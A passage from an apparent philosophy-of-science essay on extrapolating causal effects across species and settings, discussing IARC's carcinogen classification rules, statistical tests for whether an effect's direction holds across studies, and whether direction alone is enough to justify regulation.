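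Reiss concludes from the case that the more precisely researchers can predict an effect's size, timing, form and way of working, the easier it is to exclude other explanations, because an explanation that fits some increase in cancer may not fit an increase of a particular size. Steel's weaker claims therefore make other explanations harder to exclude. If researchers extrapolate only that a chemical raises the risk of cancer, almost any increase they observe in the target will fit the prediction, including one caused by something else.

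Researchers who give up on carrying over an effect's size lose less than it first appears, because they can still measure the size in the target and may still be able to carry over other details. In the smoking example, researchers measured the size of the effect in people and could have used it to exclude rival explanations without predicting it from a study of animals. With vinyl chloride, the useful prediction concerned the type of tumour, not the size of the effect. Researchers lose most when the effect in the target is small and they have no other details to carry over, because they then have little to distinguish the effect from confounding.

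A third use of earlier evidence involves a different chemical instead of a different species. Polybrominated biphenyls (PBBs) are structurally very similar to polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), which are known carcinogens. If PBBs cause cancer, researchers can expect them to do it through the same mechanisms as PCBs, and can look for those mechanisms in people. Reiss says this is not extrapolation, because it concerns two causes in one population instead of one cause in two populations. But it still relies on having learned elsewhere that chemicals with similar structures tend to act in similar ways.

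### How strong is IARC's bridge principle?

Animal experiments can also directly support a hypothesis about people if researchers have a bridge principle, which is background knowledge that makes a result in one kind of system evidence about another. Reiss takes his from rules that IARC adopted in 2006, which also appear in IARC's *Preamble* (2015). The principle is that all known human carcinogens that have been adequately tested in animals have produced positive results in at least one species. So if vinyl chloride causes cancer in people, we should expect it to cause cancer in at least one animal species, and a positive animal test directly supports the hypothesis. In Reiss's view, the animal need not be a good model for people or share the relevant mechanism with them.

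The principle can be true and still make a positive test almost worthless, because it gives no information about how often harmless substances test positive. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 chemicals cause cancer in people, and that all 100 test positive in at least one species. What a positive test is worth then depends on the other 900:

| Share of harmless chemicals that test positive | Harmless chemicals that test positive | Chance that a chemical with a positive test causes cancer in people |
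|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 53% |
| 50% | 450 | 18% |
| 100% | 900 | 10% |

A positive test raises the probability from 10% to only 18% in the middle row and leaves it unchanged in the bottom row. Testing more species could make this worse, since each extra species gives a harmless chemical another chance to test positive.

A negative result would be much more informative. If the principle had no exceptions, a chemical that never caused cancer in any animal despite adequate testing could not cause it in people. Even if only 90% of human carcinogens tested positive, along with half of harmless chemicals, just 10 of the 460 chemicals with negative tests (about 2%) would be carcinogens.

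Reiss would not accept this way of measuring support. Bayesians say that evidence supports a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis more probable. He objects that this confuses collecting relevant information with making up one's mind. In his theory, a positive animal test is direct support for the hypothesis because the hypothesis leads us to expect it, but it gives no warrant until researchers have ruled out some rival hypotheses.

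The 18% is therefore compatible with his view that direct support alone justifies very little. The bottom row, where every chemical tests positive, is more of a problem for him. A positive test there is still what researchers should expect if the chemical is harmful, so it seems to count as direct support even though it cannot distinguish harmful chemicals from harmless ones. He could reply that such a result isn't relevant to the hypothesis. But to judge that, researchers need to know how often harmless chemicals test positive, and they can't learn that from the bridge principle.

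IARC does not rely on the bridge principle alone. It acknowledges that the pattern among known carcinogens cannot establish that everything that causes cancer in animals also does so in people. But when there is strong evidence that a substance causes cancer in animals, IARC considers it biologically plausible that the substance also does so in people. It therefore treats the substance as a hazard to people unless there is further information, such as evidence of a mechanism found only in the test species. Steel calls this reasoning simple induction.

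### IARC's rules for animal evidence

Reiss uses IARC's 2006 rules for classifying substances to show that animal evidence can sometimes help to justify a hypothesis about people. Group 1 contains substances that IARC considers carcinogenic to humans, group 2A those that are probably carcinogenic and group 2B those that are possibly carcinogenic. Group 3 is for substances it cannot classify. The groups describe the strength of the evidence, not how much cancer to expect.

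Evidence from people is "limited" if a causal explanation of an association is credible but researchers cannot confidently rule out chance, bias or confounding, and "sufficient" if they can. These definitions fit Reiss's theory well, since they grade evidence by whether it excludes rival explanations. Evidence from animals is usually sufficient if a substance causes malignant tumours in at least two species, or in at least two independent studies of one species. The table compares the older rules with the 2019 version for substances with sufficient animal evidence.

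| Evidence from people | Evidence about mechanisms | 2006 rules | 2019 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Nothing strong | 2A | 2A |
| Inadequate | Nothing strong | 2B | 2B |
| Inadequate | Strong evidence from human cells or tissues | 2A in some cases | 2A |
| Limited or inadequate | Strong evidence from exposed people | 1, exceptionally | 1 |
| Inadequate | Strong evidence that the animal mechanism does not operate in people | 3, exceptionally | 3 |

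A substance with limited evidence from people and less than sufficient evidence from animals would normally be in group 2B, so sufficient animal evidence can move it up to 2A. Reiss reports that such upgrades are very rare, especially in IARC's older evaluations, though he gives no count. He suggests that the available bridge principles are too weak to justify more upgrades.

However, when Reiss quotes the rule for group 2B, he leaves out the next sentence, which allows IARC to use the group when the evidence from people is inadequate but the animal evidence is sufficient. Animal experiments can therefore be enough to classify a substance as possibly carcinogenic, even if there are no data on people. On Reiss's theory, these experiments would provide direct support but no warrant. "Possibly carcinogenic" is a weak conclusion, but IARC still reaches it by inferring from animals to people.

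The later rules weaken the bridge principle. IARC now claims only that "most" human carcinogens adequately tested in animals have produced positive results, and it describes animal carcinogens as a "potential" hazard to people. A negative animal test is therefore less decisive than the earlier wording implied. IARC still printed the 2019 text in volume 135 of its evaluations.

The rules on mechanisms have also changed in a way that fits Reiss's argument better. Under the 2006 rules, IARC could put a substance in group 2A without adequate data on cancer in people if there was sufficient animal evidence and strong evidence that the substance caused cancer in animals through a mechanism that also operates in people. This is close to comparative process tracing. Under the 2019 rules, IARC instead asks whether the substance shows "key characteristics" of carcinogens in human cells or tissues,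 such as damaging genes, suppressing the immune system or causing chronic inflammation. Researchers can establish this without working out how the substance causes cancer in rats. Both versions also let IARC put a substance in 2A if evidence about mechanisms shows that it belongs to the same class as a known or probable carcinogen, much as in Reiss's example of PBBs and PCBs, and the 2019 version requires no animal evidence for this.

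Conventional animal tests are also becoming less common as scientists develop alternatives, according to IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019). For new chemicals, there may be fewer animal results for a bridge principle to connect to people.

### Does a bridge principle bring extrapolation back in?

Steel could reply that Reiss has renamed extrapolation instead of replacing it. Suppose a toxicologist learns that a chemical causes cancer in rats and becomes more confident that it does so in people. She has extrapolated, whichever hypothesis she started with. She also needs to have established the claim about rats, because a badly run animal experiment would not support any conclusion about people.

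The bridge principle itself generalises from carcinogens that scientists have studied to ones they haven't. The known ones may be unrepresentative, perhaps because scientists find it easier to identify carcinogens that act similarly in many species. Weinberger raised the same problem about Steel's reliance on past comparisons between species.

Reiss can answer that he has not drawn any conclusion about people from the rats, because he uses the principle only to obtain direct support, which provides no warrant. But this answer works only as long as the animal evidence provides no warrant. To get warrant from it, researchers would have to rule out that the animals' tumours came from a mechanism people don't have. The obvious way is to compare the mechanisms in the two species, as Steel proposes. In the earlier example, suppose such comparisons eliminated 360 of the 450 harmless chemicals that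 tested positive, and none of the harmful ones. The chance that a remaining chemical causes cancer in people would rise from 18% to 53%.

Reiss partly concedes the point, allowing that with better bridge principles animal evidence could do more to justify hypotheses about people, and that researchers might then use some of the existing methods of extrapolation within his framework. So the two positions are compatible where animal evidence matters most, because Steel describes how to carry out one step of the inquiry into the target that Reiss outlines.

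Reiss is still right that researchers don't always need this step. Under both versions of IARC's rules, sufficient evidence in humans puts a substance in group 1 regardless of the results in animals. Data on exposed people also reflect the combined influence of all the paths from a cause to its effect, including any that work against each other. These data can therefore help researchers judge the overall direction of an effect when Steel's condition of consonance cannot be established.

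Such data exist only if people have been exposed. IARC points out that for some chemicals they may never exist, because evidence of harm in animals or other experimental systems may be enough to keep a chemical away from people. For those chemicals, researchers who start with a hypothesis about people will have to rely on animals, human cells and similar chemicals, and make the same kinds of assumptions as researchers who start with the rats.

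## How often direction reverses, and how to test for it

Steel and Weinberger disagree about how anyone could know that an effect has kept its direction, but how often effects keep their direction is a question of fact. A clearly positive effect that keeps its size also keeps its direction, so Steel's view depends on the cases where the size changed a lot. If effects nearly always kept their direction in those cases, researchers could expect a positive effect in a new target even when they couldn't trace the mechanism. Past comparisons would also supply some of the knowledge about effect sizes that Weinberger says is necessary.

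The direction of an effect can fail to transfer because the effect reverses or disappears in the target. Either way, a claim of positive causal relevance is false there. Some published counts cover only reversals, while others consist mostly of disappearances.

### Disagreement that comes from noise

A reversal is real if the true effects have opposite directions, as in the second version of the carrier example. It is only noisy if the true effects agree and the estimates differ by chance. The standard error of an estimate measures how far chance typically moves it from the true effect. Suppose that a cause has the same positive effect in two places, and that this effect equals one standard error in each study. Each estimate then has an 84% chance of being positive and a 16% chance of being negative, so the two disagree in direction with probability

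2 × 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.27.

More than a quarter of such pairs would look like reversals even though nothing has reversed.

| True effect, in standard errors | Chance that one estimate has the wrong direction | Chance that two estimates disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 43% |
| 1 | 16% | 27% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Noise can also hide a real reversal. If the true effect is one standard error above zero in one place and one standard error below zero in the other, the two estimates will have the same sign 27% of the time.

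Researchers often treat a statistically significant result and a non-significant one as conflicting. Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, warn that this very often leads people to reject real agreement. For example, if two studies have the same true effect, equal to two standard errors in each, each study has about a 52% chance of reaching significance at the usual 5% level. About half of such pairs will have one significant and one non-significant result.

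Standard errors also describe only the noise within a study. Schorfheide and You (2025), in *Uncertainty in Empirical Economics*, used estimates from baseline studies to predict those from later validation studies, across many groups of studies. They found that the reported uncertainty did not match how often these predictions came true. A small standard error therefore does not guarantee that a second study will find a similar estimate.

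### Testing for a positive effect in several settings

To show that an effect is positive in many settings, a researcher needs a test that allows for noise in each of them. *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) proposes one for sign-generalization, which aims to carry over only the direction of an effect, whereas effect-generalization aims to carry over its size. Researchers test the cause under several deliberately varied conditions, called purposive variations, which can involve different people, versions of the treatment, outcomes or places.

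To draw a conclusion about a target outside the study, researchers have to assume that the effect there lies between the smallest and largest effects in the variations. Egami and Hartman call this the range assumption. For example, if the true effects in three countries are 2, 5 and 9 points, then under this assumption the effect in the target is between 2 and 9 points, and therefore positive. Researchers can't check the assumption without measuring the effect in the target, but they can make it more plausible by including some variations in which they expect the cause to work worse than in the target and others in which they expect it to work better.

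The range assumption is much weaker than the assumptions needed to transfer an effect size, but it is still an assumption about effect sizes. It implies that the effect in the target is no smaller than the smallest one studied. Weinberger said that researchers need some such limit on how far the effect can have fallen, and purposive variation gives them a way to argue for one. If a treatment still helps in a setting chosen because it was unfavourable, they only have to argue that the target is no less favourable.

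The strictest test requires a significant positive effect in every variation. Egami and Hartman also use a more flexible one, the partial conjunction test, which provides evidence that the effect is positive in at least *r* of *K* variations. Suppose separate experiments in four countries give one-sided p-values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.20. Each p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable as the one observed if the cause had no effect in that country.

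If the effect were positive in fewer than three countries, at least two of the four effects would be zero or negative. The possibility that is hardest to rule out is that these are the two with the weakest evidence. Researchers therefore combine the two largest p-values, using a method of the statistician Ronald Fisher:

−2 × (ln 0.03 + ln 0.20) = 10.23.

If neither effect were positive, this number would exceed 10.23 with a probability of at most about 0.037, which is the upper tail of a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. That is below 0.05, so the researchers can conclude that the effect is positive in at least three of the four countries. With the p-values sorted from smallest to largest, the general formula is

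$$\tilde p_{(r)} = \Pr\left(\chi^2_{2(K-r+1)} \ge -2\sum_{i=r}^{K} \ln p_{(i)}\right)$$

Fisher's method requires independent p-values, which separate experiments in different countries provide. If several of the outcomes come from the same people, the p-values are not independent, so researchers can instead multiply the *r*-th smallest p-value by *K* − *r* + 1.

| Claim | p-value if the results are independent | p-value if they may not be |
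|---|---|---|
| Positive in at least one country | 0.00006 | 0.004 |
| At least two | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| At least three | 0.037 | 0.06 |
| All four | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The experiment in the fourth country may have been too small to detect an effect, so the bottom row does not show that the effect there is absent or negative. But the row weakens the conclusion about a new target. If one of the four effects might be negative, the range of effects might extend below zero, and the target's effect might be in that part of the range. Egami and Hartman regard positive effects in most variations as strong evidence, which seems reasonable, but the range assumption alone no longer implies that the target's effect is positive.

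One of their applications is an experiment that the political scientist Lauren Young ran in Zimbabwe in 2015 with 671 opposition supporters. Interviewers asked some of them to describe something that frightened them, and others to describe something relaxing. Some described political fears and some described other fears. Young expected fear to make people less willing to dissent and more pessimistic about both the risk of repression and whether others would dissent.

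Egami and Hartman tested the first hypothesis with two versions of the treatment and 13 measures of willingness to dissent, and found support for the predicted direction in all 26 estimates. They had 24 estimates for each of the other two hypotheses, and found support in 12 for one and 18 for the other. Thinking about political fears made people more pessimistic about repression, but the evidence was too weak to show that thinking about other fears did the same.

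Egami and Hartman apply these results only to low-risk dissent, because the effect on more dangerous acts may well lie outside the range that Young measured. The experiment also took place in one country at one time, so it has no variation across countries to support a conclusion about other autocracies.

They also tested a coordinated set of experiments in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda that gave voters information about politicians' performance. Only one of the 24 estimates was statistically significant, and the test never showed an effect in the predicted direction. No country showed a clear effect to begin with, so this was not a reversal.

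### Matching what studies compare and measure

Two studies can also disagree in direction because they did different things. Slough and Tyson describe a study by its setting, its contrast (the two conditions it compares) and its measurement strategy. They then divide the difference between two estimates into three parts:

difference = noise + target discrepancy + artifactual discrepancy.

The target discrepancy is how much the effect would differ between the two settings if both studies had used the same design. The artifactual discrepancy is how much it would differ between the two designs within one setting.

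In the invented dose-response curve from earlier, the risk of disease was 10% at no exposure, 30% at two units a day and 16% at four. Suppose that people in two towns respond in exactly this way. Researchers in the first town compare no exposure with two units and find that the risk rises by 20 percentage points. In the second town, everyone already takes in two units, so researchers compare two units with four and find that the risk falls by 14 points. The 34-point difference between the two results comes entirely from the doses the researchers compared.

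Differences in design can also produce false agreement. Suppose that in a third town the risk is 10% without exposure, 15% at one unit and 8% at two. A team that tests one unit there will find an increase, as the team in the first town did with two. But if both teams had tested two units, they would have found an increase of 20 percentage points in the first town and a decrease of 2 in the third. Differences in measurement cause similar problems. In the earlier income example, a team that measured mean income would report the opposite effect from a team that measured mean log income, even though the policy was the same.

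Slough and Tyson call two studies harmonized if they use the same contrast and the same measurement strategy. A mechanism has sign-congruent external validity between two settings if its effect has the same direction in both for almost every contrast and measurement strategy. They prove that the true effects in a set of harmonized studies share a direction if and only if the mechanism has this property. They also prove that when the mechanism has this property, only harmonization guarantees that the studies' true effects agree.

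Studies with different designs will often agree, even though agreement isn't guaranteed. If the risk rises with every additional unit in both towns, for instance, one unit and two units will both look harmful compared with none. Researchers who know that the risk rises this way can compare the two studies without matching the doses. Monotonic effects, in Steel's sense, therefore make direction easier to compare as well as more useful, but researchers first have to establish that the effect is monotonic in each place.

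Slough and Tyson warn that although more studies reduce the influence of noise, each one with a different design adds another way for the directions to differ. They recommend first repeating one design in new settings, then varying the design within a single setting, and only then changing both.

### Laboratory and field

Psychologists have often compared laboratory and field results. Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, extended a 1999 study that had found good agreement between the two across 38 research topics. He took 217 pairs of results from 82 meta-analyses, which average the findings of earlier studies. Each pair consisted of a laboratory result and a field result on the same question.

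The correlation between laboratory and field effects was about 0.7. But *Great Results in the Psych Lab* (Association for Psychological Science) reports that the effect reversed direction in the field in 30 of the 217 pairs, or 14%. The other 86% kept their direction, although *Do psychology findings replicate outside the lab?* (Jarrett, 2012) reports that effect sizes often differed greatly.

The reversal rate varied a lot between fields. Fradera (2012), in *How do occupational psychology lab experiments hold up in the real world?*, reports that only 2 of 71 effects in occupational psychology (under 3%) changed direction. The rate in social psychology was roughly a quarter. Laboratory studies of differences between men and women did particularly badly.

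Noise could produce much of this pattern. If every true effect were the same in the laboratory and the field, and equal to 1.4 standard errors in each, 14% of pairs would still disagree in direction. The reversal rate in occupational psychology would correspond to effects of about 2.2 standard errors, and the rate in social psychology to effects of about 1. This fits Fradera's observation that social psychologists report many more small effects. *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* also reports in its abstract that large laboratory effects held up better in the field. However, an average of several studies usually has a smaller standard error than a single study, so noise may not explain all 30 reversals. Checking this would require the standard errors for each pair.

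Mitchell's explanation amounts to poor harmonization. Occupational psychologists try to reproduce the workplace in the laboratory, while social psychologists more often try to produce the same thoughts or feelings by different means, so their laboratory and field studies may not test the same cause. If so, some of the reversals in social psychology are artifacts of comparing different causes, and the low rate of reversal in occupational psychology is the better guide to what happens when only the setting changes.

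### Four experiments in seven countries

In early 2023, political scientists ran a study that avoids many of these problems. They took four well-known American survey experiments on international relations and repeated them in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. They registered their plans in advance and gave respondents in every country the same treatments and questions at the same time. Each country had about 3,000 attentive respondents. The table gives the results of Egami and Hartman's test and compares the average effect across the seven countries with the original study's effect.

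| What the experiment tested | Countries with support for the predicted direction | Average effect compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people disapprove of a leader who makes a threat and then backs down | 7 of 7 | About half |
| Whether people judge foreign investment by how the investor's country treats their own firms | 7 of 7 | About two-thirds |
| Whether international law makes people less willing to support torture | 5 of 7 | Similar |
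| Whether people are less willing to attack a democracy | 5 of 7 | About half |

In the third experiment, the two remaining countries narrowly missed the threshold. Taking each country and experiment separately, 25 of the 28 estimates were significant in the predicted direction and none in the opposite direction. The clearest failure was in India, where people were about as willing to attack a democracy as a non-democracy. The estimated effect there was −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.08), so the effect was absent or very small. Indian respondents also expressed the weakest support for democratic norms, which the researchers think may partly explain the result.

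These results are good evidence that direction can hold across very different countries. But the researchers chose experiments that had produced robust effects in the United States and that tested theories meant to apply widely. They also found that different kinds of people responded in similar ways, so the study included few of the effects most likely to reverse. All seven countries were democracies, and the outcomes were answers about hypothetical situations.

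The study provides weaker evidence that effect sizes changed with the setting. It was too small to detect differences in effect size between countries, and the original American estimates may have been too high.

### Development programmes

The direction of effects is much less consistent for development programmes. Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, compared similar programmes in different places and found that their effects varied widely. Her data came from 635 papers, with 15,024 estimates for 20 kinds of programme, according to *Generalisability*, a chapter of an online guide to trial design. For a typical combination of programme and outcome, using one study to predict the direction of the effect in another would give the right answer 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

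Predictions of effect size did even worse, with a typical error of about 249%. If that is a percentage of the effect in the new setting, a prediction of a true 4-point effect would typically be off by about 10 points.

Vivalt calculates the 61% chance of getting the direction right from a statistical model that accounts for the average effect, how much true effects vary between settings and how noisy the studies are. The figure therefore does not mean that Vivalt observed reversals in 39% of pairs. Suppose there is no noise and a programme's true effects follow a bell curve whose mean is 0.63 standard deviations above zero. The effect is then positive in about 74% of settings, and two settings chosen at random have effects in the same direction about 61% of the time (0.74² + 0.26²).

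In that example, someone who always predicted a positive effect would be right 74% of the time, while someone who copied the direction from one other setting would be right only 61% of the time. The usual direction of a programme's effect is therefore better evidence than its direction in one setting. This is a problem for new programmes, because researchers often have only a single study to extrapolate from.

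However, many effects in such a model are close to zero, so their direction is hard to predict, but getting it wrong may not matter much. The 61% also describes predictions that ignore how the programmes differed. Vivalt found that including such information reduced the variation appreciably. For instance, programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or non-governmental organisations. Steel would expect researchers who also understood the mechanisms to do better than 61%, but these data don't show how much better.

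### Rats, mice and patients

In 1989, Lois Gold and colleagues compared cancer test results for 392 chemicals that had been tested in both rats and mice. The results matched for 76% of the chemicals, meaning that a chemical caused cancer in both species or in neither. Since slightly under half of the chemicals caused cancer in each species, about 50% would have matched by chance.

The disagreements are mostly cases like aflatoxin, where an effect found in one species does not appear in the other, and they don't show that a chemical that causes cancer in rats prevents it in mice. Chemicals can lower the rate of some tumours, for example when high doses slow an animal's growth, but tests for carcinogens classify a chemical by the tumours it increases. Agreement between the species is therefore evidence about whether a harmful effect is present, but not much evidence about whether the overall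 effect has reversed.

Errors in the tests make even this evidence hard to interpret. An experiment with about 50 animals in each group can easily miss a weak carcinogen. If a chemical causes cancer in only one of the two species and the test in that species misses it, both results are negative and count as agreement. In 1995, Lin, Gold and Freedman showed that an observed agreement of 75% was compatible with a true agreement of 20% to 100%.

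In medicine, the statistician Richard Peto argued in the early 1980s that treatments will often help some groups of patients more than others, but that unexpected reversals between groups are rare. Statisticians call a difference in size a quantitative interaction and a reversal a qualitative interaction. In 1985, Gail and Simon published a test for reversals. Researchers divide the estimated effect in each group by its standard error and square the result. They then add up these squares separately for the groups with positive estimates (*Q*⁺) and those with negative estimates (*Q*⁻). They conclude that there is a reversal only if

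$$\min(Q^+, Q^-) > c$$

where *c* is 2.71 for two groups, 4.23 for three and 5.43 for four, at the 5% level. Both sums have to be large, so one clearly positive group and one slightly negative group are not enough.

In ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin after suspected heart attacks, the investigators divided about 17,000 patients by star sign to show how misleading subgroups can be. Aspirin appeared to raise deaths by 9% (standard error 13) among patients born under Gemini or Libra and to lower them by 28% (standard error 5) among everyone else. Dividing each effect by its standard error and squaring gives (9 ÷ 13)² = 0.5 and (28 ÷ 5)² = 31. The smaller is far below 2.71, so the trial provides no evidence that aspirin harms patients born under those two signs.

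The test also misses many real reversals. Suppose a treatment clearly helps one group and harms another by one standard error of the second group's estimate. Researchers would detect the reversal only about 26% of the time. Some reversals may therefore seem rare because trials include too few patients from the groups that a treatment harms. Doctors also try to keep patients out of trials when they expect the treatment to harm them. Peto's claim is therefore more useful for extrapolating to patients like those in a trial than to those it excluded.

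Slough and Tyson's test for comparing directions has the same limitation, because its null hypothesis is also that the directions agree. Egami and Hartman's test instead requires researchers to show that each effect they count is positive. Suppose the estimated effect is three standard errors above zero in one country and half a standard error below zero in another. Gail and Simon's test would find no reversal, but Egami and Hartman's would not show that the effect is positive in both countries. Small studies therefore make direction look more stable under Gail and Simon's or Slough and Tyson's test, and less stable under Egami and Hartman's.

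### What selective publication does to the figures

Journals are more likely to publish some results than others, which can make the direction of an effect look much more stable than it is. Suppose a cause has a true effect of plus one standard error in half of all settings and minus one in the other half. A study has about a 17% chance of finding a significant positive effect in the first kind of setting and a 0.15% chance in the second. If journals publish only significant positive results, 99% of published studies will come from the first kind of setting, and all of them will report a positive effect even though the true effect is negative in half of all settings.

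Selection for statistical significance also exaggerates effect sizes. If the true effect is one standard error, an estimate has to be about twice as large as the truth to reach significance. When somebody repeats the study and reports the result whether or not it is significant, the effect will probably look smaller, even if the new setting hasn't changed it.

*Generalisability* describes a study in which the behavioural economists DellaVigna and Linos found this pattern. They compared published academic trials of nudges, which are small changes in how people are offered a choice, with 126 trials run by two American "nudge units". Nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and 1.4 in the nudge units' trials, so the average effect was positive in both sets but about six times larger in the first. They attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication,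 made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

Comparing published results with later ones will therefore tend to support Steel's view that direction transfers when size does not, even if settings make no difference to size. This objection is weaker against what the seven-country study found about direction, because the researchers registered the study in advance and reported every result. But the explanation for the gap between the nudges could also account for part of the drop in effect size from the original experiments.

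Selective publication can also make reversals look more common. If journals publish significant results in either direction and the true effect is half a standard error, about 9% of the published results will have the wrong sign. Mitchell's 30 reversals could include such errors, and his 187 agreements could include pairs that agree only because journals favoured the expected result. His data alone don't show which problem is larger.

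Some evidence suggests that published results usually have the right sign for the setting they came from. *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* examines 16 collections of research from different fields and concludes that most of their statistically significant results seem to have the correct sign. In *How Often Should We Believe Positive Results?*, Vivalt and Coville used the prior beliefs of 125 experts to estimate how often studies in development economics get the sign or size wrong, and judged the large majority of their sample credible. Neither finding shows how often the sign stays the same in other settings.

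### What data would settle the question

To measure how often direction reverses, researchers would need to run the same trial of each cause in many settings, register the trials in advance and report every result. They would have to choose the causes regardless of whether earlier studies had found stable effects. The settings should be ones where people want to use the results, including some researchers expect to be unfavourable.

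The trials would also have to be large. Suppose that a cause raises a risk from 10% to 12%. If each trial had about 4,400 people in each group, this effect would equal three standard errors, and chance would make only about 0.3% of pairs of trials disagree in direction. Testing the cause in 20 settings would then take about 176,000 people. Statisticians can learn something from smaller trials by estimating how much the true effects vary, but they will be less certain about any particular reversal.

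With these data, researchers could take the pairs of settings where an effect's size differed by a factor of two or more and count how often its direction was the same. This would test the claim that direction holds when size does not. A high rate of agreement across all pairs would not be enough to support that claim, because it might come mostly from effects whose size also transferred.

To test Steel's account of why direction holds, researchers would also have to record, before each trial, whether they expected the cause to work through opposing paths, as the contraceptive pill does. If reversals mostly involved causes with known opposing paths, checking for consonance would be a good way to decide when to extrapolate a direction. If reversals were just as common where nobody had suspected an opposing path, knowing about mechanisms would give researchers little protection against the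 unknown factors that worry Weinberger.

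## Whether direction is enough to act on

A regulator who relied on Steel's extrapolation theorem might be confident that a chemical raises the risk of a disease in her country and still have no idea by how much. Restricting the chemical is worthwhile if

effect × number of people exposed × cost of each case > cost of the measure.

Suppose the chemical reaches a million people, each case costs £100,000 in treatment, lost earnings and suffering, and removing the chemical would cost £20 million a year.

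| Effect on yearly risk | Cases prevented each year | Harm avoided | Harm avoided minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 2,000 | £200 million | +£180 million |
| 0.02 points | 200 | £20 million | 0 |
| 0.002 points | 20 | £2 million | −£18 million |

The chemical raises the risk in every row, but the savings from removing it are ten times the cost in the top row and only a tenth of the cost in the bottom row. The regulator doesn't need a precise estimate to decide whether to remove it. She only needs to know whether the effect is above or below the break-even value of 0.02 points, but she can't learn that from the direction alone.

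### When the size doesn't matter

The cheaper a measure is, the smaller the effect needed to justify it. Suppose the chemical escapes from one factory's tanks, and covers for the tanks would cost £10,000 a year. The covers would pay for themselves if they prevented one case every ten years. Only a free measure is justified by any positive effect, however small, but it would be odd to demand a study to check whether the covers would prevent fewer cases than that.

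Direction is also enough when the options differ only in exposure. If two batches of peanuts have the same price and quality but only one is contaminated with aflatoxin, a food company should buy the clean batch, however small the risk. If both contain aflatoxin, the company also has to know that more is worse, because risk does not always rise with exposure. In the earlier invented example, risk peaked at two units a day, so people taking in four were safer than people taking in two.

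Researchers testing a theory may need only the direction of an effect if the theory predicts nothing else. Lauren Young's theory was that fear makes people in Zimbabwe less willing to dissent, and a decrease of any size would fit it. She would need to know the size of the decrease to explain why so few people protest against a dictatorship, since a tiny decrease could not explain much of their reluctance.

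Sometimes researchers can't estimate an effect but can show that it is at least a certain size. If the regulator learns that the chemical adds at least 0.05 points of risk, she knows that removing it will prevent at least 500 cases a year, which is more than enough to justify the cost. Reiss's parachutes are an everyday example, because nobody needs to know exactly how many lives they save to know that they are worth buying. A lower bound is still a claim about size, though, so Weinberger could fairly say that this case supports his view.

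Direction is much less useful for setting priorities. A health ministry that can afford to tackle only one of five carcinogens can't tell which removal would help most if it knows only that removing any of them would help.

### Processed meat and tobacco

Toxicologists deal with this by separating hazard from risk. *Reference Guide on Toxicology* (Eaton, Goldstein and Henifin 2025), a guide for American judges, defines a hazard as the ability of a substance to cause a particular kind of toxic effect. Risk is the probability that the effect will occur in given circumstances, and it depends on the hazard and on how much of the substance people are exposed to and for how long. A hazard claim is even weaker than a claim of positive causal relevance in a target population, because a substance can be a hazard without raising anyone's risk there if nobody is exposed to it or the doses are too low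 to have an effect.

Many people learned about the distinction in October 2015, when IARC put processed meat in Group 1, which also contains tobacco smoking and asbestos. Australia's agriculture minister called the report "a farce", according to Medical Xpress (2015), and the North American Meat Institute said that IARC had "tortured the data". Country Guide's *Processed meat can cause cancer, red meat probably can* reports the industry's milder argument that cancer risks should be assessed in the context of people's environment and way of life.

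IARC's explanation, given in WHO's *Carcinogenicity of the consumption of red meat and processed meat* (2015), is that being in the same group does not make two things equally dangerous, because the groups grade only the evidence. In an interview, IARC's *What is the outcome of the Volume 114 evaluation?*, a speaker for the agency says that its programme looks at whether an exposure can "in principle" cause cancer. WHO also passed on estimates of the number of cancer deaths each year worldwide:

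| Exposure | Estimated cancer deaths a year |
|---|---|
| Tobacco smoking | About 1 million |
| Alcohol | 600,000 |
| Air pollution | More than 200,000 |
| Diets high in red meat, if the link is causal | 50,000 |
| Diets high in processed meat | 34,000 |

The effects on one person differ even more. According to Harvard School of Public Health's *WHO report says eating processed meat is carcinogenic*, smoking raises lung cancer risk about twentyfold, while every 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily raises colorectal cancer risk by 18%. If 5% of people would get colorectal cancer anyway, eating 50 grams a day raises that to 5.9%, an increase of 0.9 percentage points. If 1% would get lung cancer anyway, smoking raises that to 20%, an increase of 19 points.

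IARC puts red meat in Group 2A, below processed meat, because it rates the evidence for red meat's association with cancer in people as limited. But if that association is causal, red meat causes more deaths than processed meat, an estimated 50,000 compared with 34,000. A government that trusted both estimates and could remove either kind of meat at the same cost would prevent more deaths on average by starting with red meat, as long as it thought the association was more than 68% likely to be causal (34,000 ÷ 50,000), even though ranking by IARC group would put processed meat first.

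None of this makes the classification of processed meat wrong or useless. IARC's speaker compares the individual risk to that of lung cancer from passive smoking, and adds that it matters for public health because so many people eat meat. In the decision formula, a large exposed population makes up for a small effect. WHO also notes that IARC doesn't make health recommendations, and that governments can weigh its findings against other risks and benefits. Meat has known health benefits, for example.

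### Rules based on hazard

Some rules do not require that weighing. A hazard-based rule restricts a substance once scientists have shown that it can cause harm, whereas a risk-based rule also requires an estimate of the harm at people's actual exposure levels.

The main argument for hazard-based rules is that an estimate of the risk is often unavailable. A full risk assessment has four steps: identifying the hazard, finding how the response varies with dose, measuring exposure, and combining the results into a statement of risk. According to Eaton and colleagues, when the European Union and the United States reformed their laws, fewer than 1% of the 60,000 to 75,000 chemicals in commerce had been through a full safety assessment, and only 10% to 20% had significant toxicity data.

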